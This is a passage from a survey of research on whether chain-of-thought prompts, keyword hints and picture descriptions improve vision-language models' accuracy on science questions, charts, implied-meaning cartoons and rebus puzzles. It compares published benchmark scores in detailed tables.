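In earlier work on school science questions, models wrote their reasoning without the visual facts they needed. *Learn to Explain* (2022) introduced ScienceQA, which has about 21,000 multiple-choice questions, most with explanations and some with images. CoT improved accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-3 and by 4 points for UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on the explanations. UnifiedQA wrote its explanation after the answer because accuracy dropped sharply when the explanation came first.

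Giving GPT-3 the dataset's own explanation as input raised its accuracy by 19 points, but that explanation is an oracle hint, which can give away the answer. For example, the explanation for a question about whether two magnets will attract or repel ends with the statement that they will attract.

In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) investigated why writing the explanation first lowered accuracy so much. They fine-tuned small language models on ScienceQA's explanations and answers rather than prompting them. A text-only model of about 200 million parameters scored 81.63% when they trained it to answer directly and 69.32% when they trained it to explain first. It scored only 69.68% even when the explanation came second, too late to affect the answer. Much of the drop therefore probably came from training such a small model to produce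 both in one output.

They then trained one model to write the explanation, or "rationale", and a second model to answer the question using the rationale as part of its input. They did this with and without image features, the vectors that a visual encoder computes from the picture.

| | Without image features | With image features |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 81.63% | 82.62% |
| Rationale, then answer | 78.57% | 85.31% |

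The rationale lowered accuracy by 3 points when the models had no access to the image and raised it by almost 3 points when they did. For a larger model of about 700 million parameters with image features, the gain was almost 6 points. Using a caption instead of the features hardly helped, with accuracy at 79.37%.

One of the magnet questions shows how the text-only version went wrong. Without the picture, it wrote that the two magnets' south poles were closest to each other, and correctly concluded from this that the magnets would repel. In the picture, a north pole faced a south pole. Zhang and colleagues attributed 56% of 50 sampled errors to invented details of this kind, and adding image features corrected about 60% of those.

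A prompt can't add image features to a model that lacks them. Modern VLMs all receive the image, but the problem remains for details they can't make out, which they will usually write about anyway.

### College exams

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared direct answering and CoT on a much harder exam in *MMMU-Pro*. They built it from MMMU by removing questions that text-only models could answer and increasing the options from four to as many as ten. They also made a version in which the whole question appears inside a screenshot or photo. Their CoT prompt required the option letter on the last line.

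CoT generally helped, but the gains varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, rose from 42.7% to 55.0% on the version with ordinary text, while the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained very little. The score of another open model, VILA-1.5-40B, dropped significantly. Yue and colleagues suggest that it had trouble following the instructions and keeping to the answer format. If so, some of the drop reflects problems with answer extraction rather than worse reasoning.

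The results by discipline are for the screenshot version.

| Discipline | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, CoT | LLaVA-OneVision-72B, direct | LLaVA-OneVision-72B, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 42.8% | 57.5% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| Technology and engineering | 23.2% | 37.7% | 20.7% | 23.0% |
| Science | 38.5% | 46.7% | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Health and medicine | 44.3% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Humanities and social science | 57.9% | 60.1% | 36.6% | 32.1% |
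| Art and design | 61.6% | 63.1% | 37.5% | 20.4% |

GPT-4o gained the most from CoT in business and engineering, where questions often require a calculation, such as finding the minimum diameter of a copper bar under a given load. It gained the least in art and the humanities. CoT lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score in three disciplines, including by 17 points in art and design.

Yue and colleagues attribute the weak results in art to the need for subjective interpretation. That can't fully explain LLaVA-OneVision's drop, because GPT-4o gained slightly on the same questions. The weaker model may have described the artworks badly or failed to keep to the answer format.

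Some of these gains may come from CoT prompts helping the model reason about the text and eliminate options, rather than use the image better, since a model can answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the image. Testing each prompt with the text alone would separate the two effects.

Yue and colleagues tested whether models answer more accurately when they copy out the question from the screenshot before reasoning about it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 49.7%, and the step made little difference for most other models. GPT-4o could already transcribe the text with about 92% accuracy, so the extra step had little to add.

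MMMU-Pro's main table reports each model's better score from two prompts. This is reasonable because no single prompt was best for every model, but the table doesn't show which prompt produced each score.

### Newer models

Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *HakushoBench*, ran the same comparison on ten models and five sets of charts and tables. Their own benchmark has 2,053 images from Japanese government white papers, each with a question that needs a short written answer. Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 6.1% without the image, which suggests the answers are hard to guess. A language model graded the answers and accepted differences in phrasing, so a gain is less likely to reflect only the format of the answers.

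| Model | HakushoBench, direct | HakushoBench, CoT | ChartQA, direct | ChartQA, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.6% | 58.6% | 70.3% | 84.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 39.4% | 51.0% | 75.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 54.1% | 62.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.8% | 67.9% | 64.9% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8% | 84.4% | 86.1% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.9% | 93.5% | 80.5% | 85.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B's 16-point gain on HakushoBench is among the clearest results in favour of CoT prompting on images. GPT-5.1 gained 15 points, but this is harder to attribute to the prompt because Sugiura and colleagues also switched its built-in reasoning from "none" to "medium" for the CoT condition. The reasoning models Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had their reasoning switched on in both conditions, so the CoT instruction added nothing on HakushoBench. On ChartQA, it raised one model's score and lowered the other's,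 each by 5 to 7 points, possibly by changing how they phrased their final answers.

On ChartQAPro, another of the five sets, the two prompts gave scores within 0.2 points of each other for all seven open-weight models. The scores would probably differ more if the CoT instruction had changed the models' replies at all, so these results are only weak evidence that CoT doesn't matter there.

Other measurements on ChartQA contradict these gains. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that CoT lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 79.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 86.3% to 82.3% for InternVL3.5-4B. Sugiura and colleagues found that CoT raised the same InternVL model's accuracy from 73.7% to 82.1%. The two CoT scores for InternVL are nearly identical, but the direct-answering scores differ by more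 than 12 points, so the wording of the direct prompt or the scoring of short answers probably determined whether CoT seemed to help.

CoT scores differ even more. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), a CoT prompt cut the ChartQA accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 82.0% to 41.8%. A structured prompt, which asked for the chart type and a table of the data before the reasoning, raised it to 73.1%. Sinha and colleagues measured 78.4% for the same model with a CoT prompt that required separate sections for the reasoning and the answer. Most of the 40-point drop therefore probably does not reflect how well the model reads charts.

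Recent results on mathematical images mostly favour written steps, provided the model is strong enough. *The Cost of Reasoning* found a clear gain on MathVista, and *Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?* (2026) reports a gain on yes-or-no questions paired with their negations. CoT improved accuracy for three of four models and made their answers to the two versions more consistent. The fourth, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, did not follow the instruction and wrote only its final answer.

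*You Only Think Once* (2026) compares the "thinking" and direct modes of small Qwen3.5 models on MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with figures. Thinking lowered accuracy from 15.3% to 14.0% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model and from 44.2% to about 40% for the 2-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 65.9% to about 68% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The two smaller models often failed to finish their reasoning and so got the question wrong. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of written steps, because the smallest model's direct replies were far longer than a bare answer requires, at about 40% of the length of its thinking replies across six sets of problems.

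Switching to a stronger model can improve accuracy much more than any of these prompts. In *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025), GPT-5 outscored GPT-4o by roughly 20 to 40 points on questions about charts, while differences between prompts were small. Adding a chart description to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one of the simpler sets.

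## Images with an implied meaning: reasoning prompts against mood, topic and rhetoric labels

To understand a political cartoon, a viewer has to notice the right details and connect them with something the picture doesn't show, such as a proverb, a pun or a social convention. This takes no arithmetic, and it isn't obvious that writing out steps or getting a word about the picture's mood would help a model do it. Two benchmark papers from 2024 each tested both kinds of prompt on the same questions and models, so their results are the most direct comparison of chain-of-thought prompts and keyword hints.

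### Two tests and five prompts

*II-Bench* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,222 images with an implied meaning, including memes, comics, posters and paintings. Its test set has 1,399 questions in English, each with six options, so random guessing would score 16.7%. A wrong option can be very close to the right one. For a picture with a glowing eye, the right answer is "the vigilance and unending watchfulness of authority", and one of the wrong options is "the ever-present nature of surveillance in society". People averaged 90.3%, and the best of the 20 VLMs tested, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 74.8%.

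*Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces CII-Bench, a Chinese counterpart with 800 questions about 698 images from the Chinese internet, including traditional paintings. The best of the 18 VLMs tested, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 64.4%, while three Chinese PhD students averaged 78.2%.

The English questions in II-Bench are easier to guess without the images than the questions in CII-Bench. Idefics2, an open model, scored 67.7% on II-Bench with the images and 47.8% without them. The lower score is still almost three times chance, although Liu and colleagues describe their text-only scores as bad. On CII-Bench, three text-only models scored between 21.7% and 32.5%.

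Both teams started from a plain prompt with the question and options. For the CoT prompt, they told the model to think through each option step by step. The other three prompts, called Emotion, Domain and Rhetoric, each added one kind of keyword hint: the image's mood (positive, neutral or negative), its topic (such as life, art or environment) or its rhetorical devices (such as metaphor or exaggeration). These are oracle hints because they came from the annotators who explained the images and wrote the questions.

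Averaging the published scores over all models gives the following changes from the plain prompt, in percentage points.

| Added to the prompt | II-Bench, average change | Models up / down | CII-Bench, average change | Models up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT instruction | −3.7 | 3 / 16 | −2.8 | 2 / 16 |
| Mood (Emotion) | +1.1 | 16 / 4 | +0.7 | 12 / 6 |
| Topic (Domain) | −0.2 | 7 / 11 | +0.4 | 11 / 7 |
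| Rhetoric | −0.3 | 5 / 15 | −1.1 | 5 / 11 |

Reasoning prompts lowered accuracy for most models on both II-Bench and CII-Bench. GPT-4o was the only model they helped on both, by 3.1 points on II-Bench and 0.8 on CII-Bench. Four models that lost more than 10 points each account for much of the average loss on II-Bench. The median loss was just over 1 point on II-Bench and 2.4 points on CII-Bench.

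The mood label is the only addition with a positive average on both tests. A gain of 1.1 points is about 16 questions out of 1,399, which could easily be luck for any single model. The better evidence is that 16 of 20 models improved. If the label made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the models' results are independent, though they all answered the same questions. On CII-Bench, luck would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 about one time in four.

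### Do topic and rhetoric labels help?

In *II-Bench* (2024), the topic label lowered accuracy for more models than it helped, and the rhetoric label lowered it for three quarters of the models. These scores don't support the statement by Liu and colleagues, repeated on the project page, that both labels are "still beneficial", only less so than mood. On CII-Bench, the topic label helped slightly more often than not, with gains of over 2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-VL-Max, but the rhetoric label did worse than on II-Bench.

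They suggest that models saw few descriptions with terms like these in training. A simpler explanation for the rhetoric label is that it usually adds almost no information, because most of the images are metaphors and the question already asks what the image means. In II-Bench, 1,106 of the 1,399 questions are about images that the annotators labelled as metaphors, and in CII-Bench, 562 of the 698 images have that label.

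That makes the rhetoric label a rough control for the mood label. It has the same format and position in the prompt but contains much less information about the answer. Models scored 1.4 points higher with the mood label than with the rhetoric label on II-Bench, and 1.8 points higher on CII-Bench. This comparison is fairer than one with the plain prompt, at least on CII-Bench, where the plain prompt told models to answer without explanation and the keyword prompts did not.

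Some models did worse with each of the four additions to the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost accuracy with all of them on both tests, including 3.4 points with the mood label on II-Bench. The label was correct, so wrong information about the images can't explain that loss. The model may simply have been sensitive to changes in the prompt.

### Unreadable answers

Liu and colleagues' first explanation for the lower scores with CoT is that the scoring software found no answer in some replies and counted them as wrong. When they checked replies by hand, they found that some models wrote an analysis and then stopped, gave the text of an option without its letter, or chose several options.

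They also published how often this happened, which makes it possible to calculate accuracy on the readable replies alone.

| Model, on II-Bench | Accuracy, plain → CoT | Unreadable replies, plain → CoT | Accuracy on readable replies, plain → CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 Flan-T5-XXL | 57.8% → 42.5% | 0.0% → 15.8% | 57.8% → 50.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 73.8% → 60.0% | 0.1% → 12.4% | 73.9% → 68.5% |
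| InstructBLIP-T5-XL | 47.3% → 30.0% | 0.0% → 11.7% | 47.3% → 34.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 53.4% → 51.6% | 7.0% → 10.7% | 57.4% → 57.8% |
| GPT-4V | 65.9% → 68.4% | 4.2% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% → 68.2% | 1.3% → 0.3% | 74.9% → 68.4% |

Excluding unreadable replies removes about half of BLIP-2's 15-point drop and all of both Qwen-VL-Chat's small loss and GPT-4V's gain. GPT-4V sometimes refused to answer, and it gave a usable answer more often with the CoT prompt, but its answers were no better. Unreadable replies don't account for any of Gemini's loss.

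Across 19 of the 20 models, CoT lowers accuracy by an average of 4.1 points, but by only about 2.7 points when unreadable replies are excluded, so those replies explain roughly a third of the loss. These are approximations, because the questions with unreadable replies may have been harder or easier than the rest. The calculation leaves out GPT-4o because its published rate of unreadable replies under CoT, 10.7%, is probably a misprint. GPT-4o's rates under CoT and with the topic label are both identical to Qwen-VL-Chat's, and the 10.7% figure would imply that 85% of GPT-4o's readable replies were correct.

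The remaining loss may include some scoring errors. When a reply contained several option letters, the software picked the one that occurred most often. The CoT prompt told models to go through every option, which makes replies containing all six letters more likely. If a model argued against C for three sentences and then chose E, the software could record C as its answer, and the reply would not be counted as unreadable.

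Both teams tested LLaVA-1.6-34B. With the CoT prompt, it lost 13.8 points on II-Bench but only 1.5 on CII-Bench, where the prompt specified the exact format of the last line and none of the model's replies were unreadable. The images and language differ between the tests, but the fixed last line probably explains a large part of the gap.

### Reading too much into the picture

Zhang, Feng and colleagues explain the losses on CII-Bench differently. They examined replies from models that did worse with CoT and often found over-interpretation, in which a model answered correctly with the plain prompt but gave a more elaborate, incorrect reading with CoT. For questions the model had got wrong with the plain prompt, reasoning rarely helped and sometimes led it to choose several options.

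They add that for most models the software failed to find an answer less often with CoT, and that this explains why some models improved. In their appendix, however, this failure rate fell for only two models, rose for five and was zero with and without CoT for the other eleven. It rose by a fraction of a point for both models that improved, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B.

The eleven models with no unreadable replies lost 2.4 points on average, with MiniCPM-V 2.6 down 6.1 points and InternVL2-8B down 5.2. Missing answers can't explain these losses, which makes them better evidence for over-interpretation than anything in the text.

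One CII-Bench example comes from the comic strip *Father and Son*. The boy spills ink on the carpet and turns the stain into a drawing, and his father joins in. The recorded answer is that the picture praises innocence and curiosity. GPT-4o reasoned through the options one by one, found no emphasis on innocence, and chose an option about a teaching method that shows children the importance of discipline and rules.

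The CoT prompt may have encouraged over-inference. Zhang, Feng and colleagues wrote some of the wrong options to sound deep, and the prompt tells the model to consider each option in turn, which has it look for a case for every one. In a sample of 100 questions that GPT-4o got wrong with this prompt, they attributed 25 errors to over-inference. They didn't classify its errors under the plain prompt in the same way, so the sample can't show whether reasoning made over-inference more common.

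A larger group of errors, 36 of the 100, came from ignoring something in the image, most often its text. One picture shows a colourful bird behind a prohibition sign, with a caption that puns on the Chinese word for pornography. GPT-4o overlooked the caption and concluded that the sign forbids keeping pets. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about details it had missed, it could often describe them correctly. The CoT prompt told the model to examine the options but didn't tell it to examine the picture first.

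### How a mood label removes options

Liu and colleagues interpret the gain from mood labels as a sign that models don't understand the emotional content of images well enough. Zhang, Feng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The six answer options usually include positive, neutral and negative readings, so a mood label lets a model rule some out, whereas topic and rhetoric labels seldom do.

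A cartoon from CII-Bench shows how much this can reveal about the answer. A huge crowd gathers to sign a petition against extravagance, while a helicopter and a crane hold up the banner. The joke is that the campaign is itself extravagant. Four of the six answer options describe the event approvingly, for example as a show of unity. Of the two critical options, one is about information overload, which has nothing to do with the picture, and the other is correct. GPT-4o chose one of the approving options.

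If the prompt had included the word "negative", GPT-4o could have discarded all four approving options without understanding the joke. The question mainly tests whether the model can tell if the cartoonist admires the campaign or mocks it, and the label would have revealed this. A right answer would then show that the model can find a critical option that fits the picture, which is easier.

These gains are surprisingly small. If the options were split evenly between the three moods, a correct label would leave two of the six options, and accuracy from random guessing would rise from 16.7% to 50%. Models that get a third or more of the questions wrong should have had plenty of room to improve, yet they gained only about a point. They may already have identified the mood in most cases or failed to use the label, or the options may mostly have shared the same mood.

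Elimination alone also fits poorly with the mix of labels. On II-Bench more than half the images are labeled "neutral", the least informative mood label for a satirical drawing. On CII-Bench the three moods are about equally common, so the label should rule out more answers, but the average gain was smaller.

Neither team tested the labels without the images, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the options alone. A later section covers how far models trust hints in general, including false ones.

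### When the model writes its own keywords

A model can also come up with the keywords itself, in which case they can't leak the answer. Zhang and Niu (2025), in *Let Androids Dream*, built a method on this idea and cite the II-Bench labels as part of the reason for it. Without its optional search stage, the method has three steps, each in a separate call to the same model:

1. The model describes the image in a paragraph, with attention to any text and important objects. It hasn't yet received the question.
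2. It condenses the description into seven keywords about the image's emotion, topic and rhetoric, and looks out for puns.
3. It receives the image again with the description, the keywords, the question and the options. It reasons in writing and then answers.

The main test set has only 50 English questions from II-Bench and 50 Chinese ones from CII-Bench, so each question is worth 2 points and scores have a 95% confidence interval of ±11 to 13 points.

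GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 44% on the English questions with a plain prompt, 50% with a standard CoT prompt and 68% with the three steps. The standard CoT prompt's gain is three questions, too few to show that the prompt helped. The gain of twelve questions from the three steps is probably real. On the Chinese questions the scores were 42%, 42% and 44%, so the three steps gained one question.

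The three steps combine a description, keywords and written reasoning, and any of these could be responsible for the result. Zhang and Niu didn't test the method without the keywords, but they did use Qwen2.5-VL-7B to check whether the separate calls matter.

| How Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 46% | 40% |
| Standard CoT prompt | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Instructions about emotion, topic and rhetoric, in one call | 43.3% | 42.0% |
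| The same instructions in separate steps | 54.7% | 44.0% |
| Separate steps, plus background from the model's own knowledge | 56.7% | 44.7% |
| Separate steps, plus web search where the model is unsure | 64% | 46% |

The first and last rows come from a single run, and the others are averages of three. When given in one call, the instructions did no better than the plain prompt. When split into separate steps, they did 11 points better on the English questions, or about six questions out of 50. This suggests that separate steps may help, but repeating the runs doesn't remove the uncertainty of having so few questions.

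The difference has at least two plausible explanations. In the separate version, the model writes its description before it receives the options, so a plausible wrong option can't influence the description. The model also can't skip the description and answer directly, as it may do when given a long list of instructions. GPT-4V similarly improved on Winoground when it described the image in one turn and chose a caption in the next.

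General captions lowered BLIP-2's accuracy on photographs. But most questions in this set ask for the picture's overall meaning, so a description of its text, main objects and mood is relevant to nearly all of them.

In one English example, a princess meets a frog, as in the fairy tale. With the plain prompt, the model answered that love is not all-powerful. With standard CoT, it reasoned from the familiar story and concluded that princesses can transform frogs, another case of over-interpretation. With the full method, it gave the recorded answer, that fairy tales don't always translate to reality.

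GPT-4o-mini also did better when it had to state the meaning in its own words, so formatting is unlikely to explain the gain. Its average score on the English images rose from 2.98 to 3.84 on a five-point scale. However, GPT-4o graded these answers under instructions to give credit for identifying the image's emotion, topic and rhetorical devices. The method's keywords cover the same three things, so the grading may somewhat favour the method.

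The same three steps also raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ordinary tests, such as the college exam MMMU, where it rose by 3.0 points. Keywords about mood and metaphor seem unlikely to help with engineering problems, so part of the benefit probably comes from the description and the written reasoning.

### What web search adds

The search stage comes between the keywords and the final answer. The model writes five questions about the cultural background of its keywords and rates how confidently it could answer each one. It answers some of these itself and sends the others to a web search, then condenses the results into a summary.

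For GPT-4o-mini, this raised the score from 68% to 74% on the English questions and from 44% to 52% on the Chinese ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the search stage added 9.3 points on the English questions, of which 7.3 required web access and 2 came from the model's own knowledge.

Web search helps by adding information, much as PromptCap's captions do for photographs. Zhang and Niu blocked the benchmarks' own pages and never sent the image or the question to the search engine, but they acknowledge that other pages may discuss the same pictures. This matters for their most impressive result, on the complete benchmarks, where GPT-4o-mini with search rose from 63.5% to 81.2% on II-Bench and from 35.6% to 53.8% on CII-Bench. With so many questions, these gains can't be luck, but Zhang and Niu didn't run their method without search on the full sets, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came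 from what the model already knew.

Stronger models gained less. The full method raised Gemini 3 Pro from 76% to 82% on the English questions, or three more correct answers, and from 76% to 78% on the Chinese ones, or one more.

Other work favours guided steps over a general instruction to reason. For humour and sarcasm in images, *PunchBench* (2024) reports that a series of questions from simple to complex worked better than CoT. In *MetaphorStar*, Zhang, Niu and Li (2026) argue that prompting is often too weak to lead a model to the right interpretation. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL models to describe the image and then analyse what it implies before answering.

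### Newer models

The scores in the five-prompt comparison are out of date. In June 2024, the II-Bench project page already listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 80.9%, 6 points above the best model in the paper. Zhang and Niu later measured Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, at 81.0% on II-Bench and 64.5% on CII-Bench, the Chinese test, where it only matched the best open model of 2024.

In September 2026 they also ran several newer models on their 50 English and 50 Chinese questions, all with a plain prompt.

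| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 76% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 52% |

The table includes GPT-4o as a caution because its score on the English questions dropped 22 points between Zhang and Niu's first test and their September test. That drop is larger than the effect of any prompt on any model in the II-Bench and CII-Bench comparisons. GPT-4o scored 74% and 58% on these questions in the first test. In September, Zhang and Niu reached the models through a third-party service and couldn't verify which versions it provided. Refusals also counted as wrong, which may have lowered some of the other scores.

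The best of these models got 44 of the 50 English questions right without help from the prompt, so a hint could correct at most six more answers. Several of the models also reason by default. Zhang and Niu gave none of them a mood label or a separate CoT prompt, so it is unknown whether either would still change their answers.

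## Picture puzzles: clues that models can and cannot use

A rebus is a picture that stands for a word or phrase. To solve one, you identify the letters and objects and then read them in an unusual way, such as by saying them aloud or treating their position as a preposition. Researchers can give a model any one of these steps as a clue and measure how much it helps. Mood labels on cartoons raised models' scores by only about one point, but puzzle clues can be more specific, and some help far more.

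### One rebus, step by step

Kraaijveld, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COLUMBUS*, give an example that consists of the text "MO1111ON", with the letters in blue. The options are "over the moon", "once in a blue moon", "once in a purple moon" and "blue moon". A solver has to:

1. see the letters MO, four 1s and the letters ON, and notice that the letters are blue;
2. join MO and ON into "moon", although the digits separate them;
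3. read the colour as a word, which gives "blue moon";
4. say the digits aloud as "ones", which sounds roughly like "once";
5. read the position as a word, because the ones are *in* the moon;
6. recognise "once in a blue moon" as an idiom.

Step 1 requires perception, steps 2 to 5 require inference, and step 6 requires knowledge of English. The clues below replace different steps, and their wording is invented for this rebus.

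| Type of clue | Example | What the solver still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | "Use colour, position and wordplay." | All six steps, with some idea of what to try |
| Elements | "The word MOON in blue, and the number 1111." | Steps 3 to 6 |
| Relation | "The number is inside the word." | Steps 1 to 4, and 6 |
| Theme | "The answer is an idiom." | Steps 1 to 5, with fewer possible answers |

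The answer options are also clues. A model that identifies only "blue" and "moon" can rule out two of the four.

### Naming the skill

Lee, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Puzzled by Puzzles*, tested models on 432 hand-made English rebuses without answer options. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best of the models, with 54.6%, followed by o4-mini with 48.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 40.0%. Non-experts scored between 16% and 37%, and experts scored 76%. Lee, Ge and colleagues then tried several changes to the prompt on some of the models.

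| Model | Plain prompt | One solved example | Skills named | Caption instead of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 48.2% | 45.8% | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 18.8% | 19.0% | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.3% | not tested | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.0% | 3.4% | not tested | 3.2% |

The solved example hardly helped, even though it included written reasoning. The reasoning behind a rebus about "four 1s in my life" is of little use for solving the next puzzle, which may depend on a crossed-out word.

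The skill clue listed which of 11 skills, such as spatial reasoning or wordplay, each puzzle required. GPT-4o scored 2 points higher with it, a gain of about nine puzzles that could be luck. The gain was only 1 point when a language model judged the answers and allowed small differences in wording. Lee and colleagues suggest that models may be able to identify the kind of reasoning a puzzle needs but not carry it out. The clue may also have been too vague to test this. The two most common skills were reading text (340 puzzles) and recognising images (301), so much of each list gave the model no new information.

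The breakdown by skill covers only the plain prompt, so it is unclear which skills the clue helped with. Under that prompt, o3 solved 78% of puzzles that involve counting or arithmetic but only 33% of those that depend on something missing or crossed out. These groups are small, with 18 and 12 puzzles respectively.

Changing the wording of the prompt mattered even less. GPT-4o scored 18.8%, 19.2% and 19.7% with three different prompts, even though the last one included general tips, such as that words written backwards often mean "back".

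In a more informative test, GPT-4o was told to describe every picture in detail without guessing the answer, and the models tried to solve the puzzles from these captions alone. o4-mini solved 41% of the puzzles this way, more than twice as many as GPT-4o solved with the pictures. GPT-4o's main weakness was inference, since on at least 22% of the puzzles it described the picture well enough for o4-mini to find the answer but did not find it itself.

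The plain prompt may have made this worse by asking for the answer before the reasoning. *Reasoning Riddles* (Movva, 2025) tested both orders on 221 other rebuses. Claude Opus 4 got 42.1% right when it answered first and 50.7% when it described the picture and explained how the parts fit together before answering. The gain of about 19 puzzles is larger than any clue in the table above produced.

### Describing the picture

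The 1,005 puzzles in COLUMBUS are easier because each has four answer options. GPT-4o scored 80.9% on text-only puzzles and 83.3% on those with icons, while people scored 98% and 93%.

Kraaijveld and colleagues added human-curated information to the prompt in stages. Explaining that the picture was a rebus raised accuracy by about 3 points. Listing the elements added another 12 points on text puzzles and 15 on icon puzzles, and brought GPT-4o above 90%. Describing how the elements were arranged added only 1.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. These gains are averages over several models, including a text-only model that had no other information about the picture, so they may overstate the benefit for VLMs.

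The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on the elements and neglect the spatial relations between them. But GPT-4o did best on puzzles with spatial relations and worst on those that alter a single element, for example by reversing a word. A description of the arrangement may have helped GPT-4o little because it could already make that out from the picture.

The list of elements is an oracle hint that supplies some of the inference as well as the perception, so the large gain from it does not prove that models saw the elements badly. A program built each picture from its answer, and the list came from the same plan. For "MO1111ON", the list would contain the word "moon", which a solver would otherwise have to piece together.

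Models gained less from lists they wrote themselves. When GPT-4o first listed the elements and their relations, its score barely changed on text puzzles and fell by 4 points on icon puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained about 8 points on both types, but the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 2 points on text puzzles and 5 on icon puzzles.

### Pointing to the detail

A clue can also direct attention to part of an image without identifying what is there. *Visual Riddles* (Bitton-Guetta, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 realistic images, each with a hidden detail needed to answer a question. In one, a man sits on a bed scratching his arm, and the question is why. The hint is "Look at the nightstand", where there is a mosquito. Without hints, people answered 82% of the questions correctly, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered 40%.

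For 164 riddles, the designers also supplied a web page with background knowledge, which they call an attribution. For example, a riddle about the probable sex of a cat with calico fur comes with a page explaining that calico cats are almost always female. The table gives accuracy with five answer options and with free answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the free answers against the recorded answer.

| Model | Options: plain | Hint | Web page | Free answer: plain | Hint | Web page |
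|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 83% | – | 50% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 69% | 82% | 38% | 61% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 66% | 72% | 53% | 62% | 29% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 41% | 62% | – | 34% | 47% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 45% | – | 39% | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 24% | 30% | – | 21% | 16% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17% | 29% | – | 19% | 30% | – |

Gemini's 53% for its own free answers is probably too generous, since human graders gave it 40%.

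The hints helped most models a lot. GPT-4 gained 24 points with answer options and 23 without, so it wasn't just matching the hint to an option. If "look at the nightstand" is enough, the model can already recognise a mosquito and knows that mosquitoes bite, but it hadn't worked out that the nightstand mattered. Some hints may still give away part of the answer. One question asks whether a resort could be in Krabi, in tropical Thailand, and the hint is to look at the mountains. A model might guess from those words alone that the mountains are snowy.

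Some of the gain with options may also come from models being more willing to answer. One of the five options was "cannot determine", which GPT-4o chose 17% of the time without a hint. When it chose another option, it scored 67%, 12 points above its overall score.

Providing the web pages raised models' scores on multiple-choice questions but lowered them on open-ended ones. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues think models struggled to filter out irrelevant details in the long text. In the multiple-choice version, the page's subject may have revealed the right option. For example, in a riddle about protecting oneself from snakes in a forest, only the correct option mentions the kakapo, a bird from New Zealand, which has no land snakes. A page about the kakapo would point to that option even if the model hadn't detected the bird in the picture.

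Missing knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Models averaged 21% on the riddles that came with a web page and 26% on the rest, which depended less on outside knowledge.

The researchers also tried to measure perception and reasoning separately by replacing the images with captions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 23% with its own captions and 50% with human ones. They call this 27-point difference a "visual recognition gap" and the remaining 32 points up to the human score a "reasoning gap". I think the first figure overstates the effect of poor perception. Gemini scored 40% with the image itself, so the human captions added only 10 points. Those captions were also the prompts that the designers had used to create the images, so they named the crucial detail and left out most distractions. The reasoning gap partly reflects missing knowledge, because the human participants could use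 search engines.

### What the explanations show

The explanations Movva collected from o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 include examples of all three kinds of failure. A written explanation may not match how a model reached its answer, but it can show that the model misread something.

Some errors began when the models misread the image. One rebus shows only the top half of the word "DOZEN", for "half a dozen". The Claude models read a complete "DOZEN" and gave answers such as "dirty dozen". o3 read "SE7EN" in one attempt and "NO7EN" in another, which it turned into "frozen". The models seem to have filled in the missing half with whatever made a familiar word. A clue about how to reason can't correct a misread image. Puzzles about missing or crossed-out things had the lowest average score in the study, at 23%.

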